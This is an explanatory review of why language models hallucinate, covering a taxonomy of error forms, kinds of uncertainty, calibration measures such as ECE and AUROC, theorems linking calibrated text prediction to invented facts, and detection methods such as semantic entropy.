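# How uncertainty representation shapes the form of errors in language models

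## Kinds of error and kinds of uncertainty

When a user asks a large language model for information that the model does not have, it may produce a plausible false statement and present it as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. It may also hedge, decline to answer or run a search. The response depends partly on how the model represents uncertainty: whether it has a signal of what it does not know, whether that signal is accurate, and whether the signal controls the text it produces. A model can have an inaccurate signal, or an accurate one that does not control its text.

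A birthday is a convenient test case because it can't be inferred from anything else about a person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. The prompt requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

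The model could instead have given the same wrong date every time, or attached a warning to it. It could have answered "sometime in autumn", which would have been true but less specific than the question required. It could also have replied "I don't know", asked which Adam Kalai the user meant, or searched the web. Models seem to rarely ask for details, even when doing so would obviously help. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each one invented an expansion, and none asked where the user had met the acronym. Claude's answer, "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", does not fit the letters.

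OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, where abstention means declining to answer. That is enough for a scoreboard, but it lumps together mistakes that have different causes and need different remedies. A finer division looks like this:

| Form of error | Example, for the birthday question | How to find it |
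|---|---|---|
| Unstable error | "3 July", then "15 June", then "1 January" | Ask the same question several times |
| Stable error | "3 July" on every attempt | Check a reliable source; repetition reveals nothing |
| Hedged error | "Possibly 3 July, but I am not sure" | Check a source; the reader at least has a warning |
| Vague or omitted content | "Sometime in autumn", or a biography with no birth date | Compare the reply with what the user asked for |
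| False abstention | "I don't know", from a model that would have given the right date | Make the model guess, then grade the guess |
| Wrong report of confidence | "3 July, 95% certain", where such answers are seldom right | Collect many answers and compare stated confidence with results |

The forms overlap. A stable error can carry a hedge, and a wrong report of confidence can accompany either a correct or a false answer. False abstention is the easiest to overlook, because the model never gives the answer that would reveal it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes and provides no answers. A test that counts only false statements would therefore rank such a model first.

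Testing a model only once cannot show whether an error is stable. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3 a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain, and both got it wrong. When the order of the options was shuffled, one version's answer changed with the order, but the other always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Inconsistent answers confuse a user who asks twice, whereas a model that repeats the same wrong answer spreads that misinformation to everyone who asks.

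Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Ganesh and colleagues note that some researchers call the random kind of error "confabulation". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the same word for errors that survive every rephrasing of the question. A misconception that a model consistently repeats is therefore a confabulation under the second definition but not the first. Kim, Gal and colleagues also reserve "hallucination" for errors without any expressed doubt. They audited papers on hallucination from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

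### How a model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, stress that each step produces a new distribution. A reply of twenty tokens therefore has twenty sets of probabilities, none of which gives the probability that the reply is true.

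Suppose the text ends with "was born on the". For a famous person, the model might put 97% of the probability on the right day of the month. For an obscure person, it might put about 3% on each day. If the software samples a token at random from this distribution, repeated runs on the obscure person give different dates, and the error is unstable. If the software always takes the likeliest token, it gives the same date every time, even though the distribution is nearly flat. Repeating a question is therefore informative only when the software samples at random or the experimenter varies the wording. A model that puts 90% on the wrong day will usually repeat its error even under random sampling.

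Developers build these models in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, producing a base model that continues a document in a likely way. OpenAI notes that pretraining text does not label statements as true or false, so the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on example conversations; preference training, in which people or other models judge which of two replies is better; and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Pretraining shapes the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and post-training strongly affects whether it tends to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer.

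### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model can be uncertain for two different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could remove it. The birthday is an example, because the date exists and one good document would supply it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mostly on English text that then has to work in a language with little written material.

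Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, where no amount of training data can improve on a forecast of 50% heads. In language, ambiguity is the more common source. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, list questions such as "Who was the president?", which depends on the year, and "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. A model could know every fact about all three versions and still have no single answer. Asking the user which version they mean would help by replacing the question with a clearer one. Similarly, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model may know an answer and still produce several valid replies, because several phrasings are equally correct.

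There is a standard way to write the distinction down. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. Let *x* be the question, *y* the answer, *D* the training data and *w* the model's internal parameters. Then, as Kang and colleagues set it out,

$$H[p(y \mid x, D)] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

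The left side is the total uncertainty. The right side is calculated over many versions of the model, all consistent with the same training data. The first term is the average uncertainty within each version, which is the aleatoric part. The second term measures how much the versions disagree, which is the epistemic part. For the coin, every version gives 50%, so there is no disagreement. For the birthday, each version might be sure of a different date, and then all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Training many copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most practical methods use one model and do not separate the two parts cleanly. A hesitant answer may therefore mean that the model lacks a fact, or only that the question has several good answers.

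### Four places to look for uncertainty

In this literature, confidence is a number taken as the chance that an answer is right. Kang and colleagues group the methods for obtaining this number according to four places in or around the model.

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Multiplying them penalises long answers, since every extra token lowers the product. A common correction, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses, is to take the geometric mean. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the confidence is its cube root, about 0.71. This number mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording, a problem that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes. "30 September", "September 30th" and "the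 last day of September" split the probability between them, so each can score low even when all the probability is on that date.

Confidence can also be estimated from repeated answers to the same question. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would each score one third. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Neither method detects an error that the model repeats every time, because full agreement gives a confidence of 1.

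Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. They collect activations from many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the activations. This method requires access to the model's internals. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about whether an answer is right, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes.

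Finally, a user can ask the model how sure it is and use the reply ("90%", "fairly certain") as the confidence. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the stated number by the same next-token process as the rest of its text, and the number need not match the other three. In a hybrid method, which Terven and colleagues use as a baseline, the user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

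The four sources disagree, sometimes sharply. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a model assigned high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favoured "no". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that a probe could often pick out the correct answer from a model's repeated attempts even when most of them were wrong.

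Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They asked 30 models to answer classification questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when averaged over whole tasks, but the average correlation at the level of individual questions was only 0.135. The question-level figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

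Su and Cardie found a similar gap between judgement and behaviour in older models, of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically answered directly more than 95% of the time and asked clarifying questions at most about 5% of the time. The models may be worse at recognising ambiguity than the 60–80% figure suggests, since many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

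When two signals disagree, researchers have to compare them with the facts to tell which one to believe. Zhang and colleagues avoid treating token probabilities as the truth. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal looks better can depend on how researchers measure it, even for identical answers.

### Checking confidence against the facts

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, define it as the expected gap between a confidence level and the actual chance of being right at that level. In practice, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

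$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here *N* is the total number of answers and *n_b* is the number in bin *b*. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. The gap is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3, and if those are all its answers, the ECE is also 0.3. If it then gives ten more answers at 50% confidence and five are right, the second bin has no gap and the ECE falls to 0.15, even though the gap in the first bin is still 0.3.

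*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured the calibration of a model that predicts future events. Forecasts the model gave a 93% probability came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% came true 44% of the time. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093. A probe on its activations had an ECE of 0.044, so the activations contained better-calibrated information than the model's statements did.

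A model can achieve low expected calibration error (ECE) without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 60 of 100 questions right and labels every answer "60% confident", it is perfectly calibrated, but the label is the same for right and wrong answers.

AUROC exposes this by measuring the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same measure works for any two kinds of case, such as ambiguous and clear questions. In the example every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions in which half of all answers were right on average, and an estimator that always output 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

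Real models do something close to this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to match answers to the age of their authors and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4's figures averaged 88 with a standard deviation of 5.2, so they carried almost no information about individual answers. Across the study, the stated confidence predicted which model had produced it far better than whether the answer was correct. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence also did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had supplied the answer and as high as 60% when the assistant had.

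The opposite failure, poor calibration with good discrimination, is less serious. A model that gives 99% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1, and discarding answers below 97% removes every error. Rescaling can correct confidence scores that are too high, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

A high AUROC can also be misleading. Xia and colleagues tested a second simulated estimator, which output each question's difficulty and ignored the answer, so it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. It still scored 0.83. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore reports comparisons within a single question separately from comparisons across questions, where a probe can succeed just by detecting which questions are hard.

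The practical value of these properties depends on coverage, the share of questions that a model answers instead of declining. A system can answer only when its confidence is above a set threshold. If it answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 36 right, its coverage is 40% and its error rate among the answers given is 10%. With the constant 60% label, the system cannot lower its error rate by answering only some of the questions, because a threshold of 50% lets through all 100 answers, including the 40 wrong ones, and a threshold of 70% lets through none.

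A confidence signal that controls when a model abstains may still be a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe on the activations just before the answer predicted much of the variation in a model's confidence, but it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The model's decisions to abstain followed its confidence, and the researchers found no sign that these decisions drew on better, hidden knowledge of correctness.

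## Why a well-calibrated text predictor invents facts

Pretraining can lead a base model to produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gave the first version of this argument, which starts from the difference between predicting text and stating facts. Suppose someone is typing a message about a friend who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. If their phone suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", that is a good prediction. If the phone generated the whole message, filling in the friend, the café and the day, the message would read well but almost certainly be false. A language model uses the same probabilities to predict the next word and to generate whole statements.

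The argument has five premises:

1. The training text is a random sample from a larger body of text, and all of it is true.
2. Some of the text states arbitrary facts, such as who ate what on which day, which nobody can work out from other facts.
3. For facts of this kind, plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
4. Some arbitrary facts in the larger body of text are missing from the sample.
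5. The model is calibrated as a generator of text. If it generates certain statements with a given probability, they occur in the larger body of text with that same probability on average.

Suppose that 20% of statements in the larger body of text are missing from the sample. Roughly 20% of a calibrated model's output must then be statements that are not in the sample. Nearly all the candidates for these statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so roughly 20% of its output is false.

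Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share. Remove one training example at random and check whether the same fact appears anywhere else in the sample. It does not if the fact appeared exactly once. The share of examples whose fact appears only once is therefore about the same as the chance that the next example will be new. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate. For *n* training documents, they proved that with at least 99% probability

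$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If half of all posts about people's lunches appeared exactly once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunch posts it generated.

### From writing text to judging it

In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to prompts, replies such as "I don't know", and errors of every kind. They compared generating a valid output with the simpler job of judging whether an output is valid. Any language model can do the simpler job because it assigns a probability to every output, and a researcher can count outputs above some probability as valid and the rest as invalid. If a calibrated model judges validity badly, it must also generate errors.

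Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid outputs, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, $p$ the distribution of real text and $\hat{p}$ the model's own distribution. Half of the test consists of real text, all of it valid, and the other half consists of random errors from $\mathcal{E}$. The model labels an output $x$ "valid" if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then holds for any language model:

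$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test that it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"). The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when possible errors far outnumber valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of real text that does.

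The proof deals separately with outputs above and below the threshold. Above it, the model's only mistake in the test is to label an error "valid". Each error has a probability of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the test, but the model generates each error above the threshold with a probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test.

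Below the threshold, the only possible mistake is labeling a true statement "invalid". Suppose 20% of real text falls there. That text makes up 10% of the test, because only half of the test is real text. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ true statements, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, for a total of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be errors, and their share of the model's output is again about double the share of the test that the model gets wrong, which is 10% here. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

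Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. If 70% of a model's output lay above the threshold but only 60% of real text did, scaling down the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the loss. Training tends to make this adjustment if the model is flexible enough.

Some models never make errors, which is consistent with the bound because their δ is large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that only repeats random passages from error-free training text. If 20% of real text is missing from the training set, and possible errors outnumber training passages, all of this model's output lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text. δ is then 0.2, which cancels the 20% error rate that the theorem would otherwise guarantee. A model that always replies "I don't know"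 also has a large δ. Both models predict text poorly, so pretraining does not favour them.

### The birthday calculation

Theorem 1 does not specify how often a model will mislabel outputs, but for arbitrary facts Kalai and colleagues could work this out. They assume that each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know". A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Theorem 3 states that, with at least 99% probability,

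$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *m* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, taken from the question that has the fewest.

The key step in the proof concerns questions that the training text never answers. Training cannot depend on an answer missing from the data, so we can imagine choosing the right answer after training. The model will then do no better on average than a coin toss, no matter how it has labelled the 365 possible dates. If missing birthdays account for 20% of the text, the model mislabels at least 10% of the test, and Theorem 1 doubles this lower bound to 20%.

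Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the term 2/364 subtracts about 0.5 percentage points. With a billion training examples, the term containing *N* subtracts another 0.5 points. The model must therefore get at least 19% of birthdays wrong, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues round the 19% to 20%. The guarantee is much weaker for small datasets. With a million examples, the term containing *N* subtracts about 12 points, which leaves about 8%, minus δ.

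The theorem also shows that the bound could not be much higher. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every birthday in the training data. For anyone else, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in real text, and otherwise picks a date at random. In the case with a billion training examples, its error rate is at most about 20%.

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. If a dataset mentions one celebrity's birthday 80 times and 20 other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people are singletons. The model can memorise those 20 people's birthdays, so it doesn't have to be wrong about them. The number of singletons is only an estimate of how much is missing from the training data, and the learner's errors all concern people whose birthdays it never saw.

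### Which errors to expect

The argument predicts errors that are specific and plausible. Text about birthdays usually gives a date, so a model that imitates it will also give a date, in the right format and without a warning that it may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues saw the same pattern in more elaborate answers when they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Llama said it was "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games," from MIT in 2007. The other two gave different titles and years, and all three were wrong. Chatbots have been through post-training, so this example illustrates the theory but does not test it.

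Errors should be concentrated on rare facts that follow no pattern. Country capitals are also arbitrary, but nearly all of them appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate and the bound are both close to zero. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it can classify "Greatings" as an error even if that misspelling never appeared in its training data.

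Language models can miscount letters even though counting follows a regular rule. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the error to a poor model of the task, not to missing facts. Theorem 1 covers both causes, since either can make it hard to tell valid outputs from errors.

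A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two words before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model assigns the same probabilities to the next word in each, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

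### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration usually means that a model's confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right, which helps the model abstain. In these theorems, it means that the model's output matches the distribution of text, which forces the model to make errors.

Suppose a person's birthday is not in the training data, and writers who discuss it give a date 90% of the time and say it is unknown the other 10%. A model that matches this text will also give a date 90% of the time, and each date will have a 1 in 365 chance of being right, or about 0.3%. The model's confidence in each date could be perfectly calibrated at that same figure, and a system that abstained below even a low confidence threshold would then not give a date. But the model would still give one in 90% of its replies, because matching the text does not require it to abstain when its confidence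 is low.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem of invented facts, because the model learns how often writers say they don't know. That frequency may have little to do with which facts the model has learned. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a good assistant should be badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

Good confidence calibration does not rule out hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer wrongly every time, with 0% confidence in each answer, and have no calibration error. Conversely, a model that was always right but always reported 0% confidence would never hallucinate, despite having the worst possible calibration error.

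### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory with models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often facts were repeated, they moved the monofact rate from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to stay below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose.

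Miao and Kearns then deliberately increased miscalibration, while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by counting some training examples an extra time. Repeating 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They think repetition makes the model overconfident about facts it has already learned, so it generates doubtful ones less often.

The results for transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, were less consistent. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older transformers on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two versions of GPT-2, which is more similar to today's chatbots than T5-Small is, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

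Kalai and colleagues cite this work as largely confirming the relationship. It supports the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training. The repetition experiments are weaker support because the theorem only sets a minimum error rate. More miscalibration lowers that minimum but need not lower the actual rate. The transformer experiments also used fine-tuning on structured biographies, whereas the theorems describe pretraining on a large body of text.

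### Where the argument does not apply

The theorems do not show that every language model must hallucinate, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result that way. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never hallucinate. It uses a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can also move a model away from matching text, although Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that reward guessing hinder this change.

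Once-seen facts cannot explain invented references, which have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors list their publications on websites and CVs, and other people cite and index them, so few references should appear only once. The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate is therefore close to zero for references. Models can still invent references often without contradicting the theorem, because the bound is only a minimum.

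Kalai and Vempala suspect that the problem here lies in the model itself, which may lack the capacity to store every title alongside everything else it has learned. A database built from the same training text would be more reliable, so looking up references in it could help even if it contained nothing new.

### Does giving up calibration help?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by being badly calibrated. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, they found that it could do so reliably only by never generating anything new. They define innovation as giving some probability to statements outside the training data. Hallucination requires innovation because all the training statements are true by assumption. Das and Srivastava proved that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates.

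Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements and |*U*| the number of statements missing from the training data. The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so each has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance. Whether the model spreads probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on one, most of that probability will almost certainly fall on false statements. If *K*/|*U*| is one in a million, then with at least 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false.

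Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption, about how probability is spread over unseen facts, to stop one of their bounds from weakening as the training set grew. Das and Srivastava's bounds avoid this weakening without the assumption. However, when they express the minimum hallucination rate in terms of missing facts, they must divide it by *K* + 1. With a million true statements and 20% of the text missing, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model is at most 0.00002%, which is too small to be useful in practice. Their result is much stronger when a developer can measure how much of a model's output is new.

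The result also depends heavily on the assumption that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. A model that has learned arithmetic can produce a sum that is both new and correct, so the result applies only to arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava tried relaxing the assumption by training simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. However, the judges decided whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true, so this is weak evidence about facts. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

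### The cost of never being wrong

Another line of theory does not assume calibration and studies what a model must leave out to avoid errors. It uses a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent secretly chooses a set of valid statements from a list of candidate sets and reveals its members one at a time. The generator must eventually produce only new, valid statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is always possible, but their method becomes more restrictive over time and may end up using only a very small part of the valid set.

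A simple example shows why a generator might be cautious. Suppose the valid set is either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown cut-off upwards. After any finite number of examples, the generator cannot tell whether the numbers below the smallest example are valid. Producing them risks errors, but never producing them risks leaving out infinitely many valid numbers. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for most interesting collections of candidate sets, no generator that works token by token can both avoid errors and cover everything valid.

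Partial coverage is easier to guarantee. Kleinberg and Wei explain in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) that a generator that eventually stops making errors can always cover half of the valid set, averaged along a ranking of its members. Half is the best possible, because the opponent can reveal the other half before the generator gets to it. But an average can hide large gaps. For some collections, every such generator must leave arbitrarily large regions of related statements almost entirely uncovered. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei worked out the best coverage a generator can guarantee in every large region. When the statements lie along a line, this coverage can be anywhere from zero to one half, depending on the candidate sets. In two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible for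 one candidate set may have to do worse for another.

Allowing a few errors can restore breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator a deadline for each statement, with earlier deadlines for more important ones. For some collections, a generator that eventually stops making errors cannot guarantee covering any fixed share of the valid set on time, however generous the deadlines. If its error rate only has to shrink towards zero, it can cover half the set, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a statement's rank.

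These results concern infinite sets and unlimited time, so they do not predict error rates for real models, but they suggest that the kind of training data matters. In the basic game, as in idealised pretraining, the generator receives only valid statements. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for any countable list of candidate sets, a generator that also receives invalid statements can avoid errors and still cover everything valid. Post-training can supply such examples when people or other models mark a reply as wrong.

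## Unstable and stable wrong answers

Researchers can detect unstable errors without knowing the right answer by asking a question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023), an early tool of this kind, scores how much several replies to the same prompt differ, for example by counting the runs of words they share. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that this suits arbitrary errors but misses consistent ones. Comparing words also causes false alarms, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy to compare meanings instead, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) tested it widely.

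### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. The model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant.

Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to this question, each worded differently. Six name G12C, three name G12D and one names another protein, EGFR.

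The researcher then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent answers to "What is the capital of France?", though they differ in meaning as isolated phrases. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make these judgements. Here the ten answers form three groups, of six, three and one.

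The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

where *x* is the question, *c* is a group and *P(c | x)* is the group's share of the answers. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms are about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. Treating each wording as a separate answer would also give 2.30, as if the model had no idea.

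This version only needs the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

The score describes the question rather than a particular answer, so the user gets the same warning whether the model shows "G12C", which is correct, or "G12D".

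Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

### How well it works

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five question sets, drawn from trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and mathematical word problems. They withheld the reference passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few errors with them. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and graded a separate answer generated with very little randomness.

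Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe on the model's activations. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different set, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

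Longer texts need an extra step because two versions of a sentence can differ in topic without disagreeing about facts. If a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may discuss the person's family in one version and their career in another. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

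These tests counted every wrong answer, including the stable errors that semantic entropy cannot detect. A probe can in principle detect stable errors too, but semantic entropy still performed better. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds of mistake. The evidence is indirect, because their probe was a simple classifier trained on 400 questions from each set, so it may have done worse for other reasons.

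Current models still give unstable answers, even to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four variations on one task. The top five models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families. To pass a family, a model had to answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

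The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time. It got all 16 right for 92.4% of families, so its errors must cluster on certain tasks. But it solved every family at least once, so even those errors were stable only to a degree.

The test provides little evidence about missing knowledge, because 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in interpreting images. Kelly and colleagues also built it from prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

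### Errors that repeat

The frequency of stable errors depends on the model, the questions and how strictly researchers define "the same answer". *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a small Llama 3 model. All ten were identical for about 12% of the model's hallucinations. The proposed remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, which would turn some stable errors into unstable ones that semantic entropy can detect.

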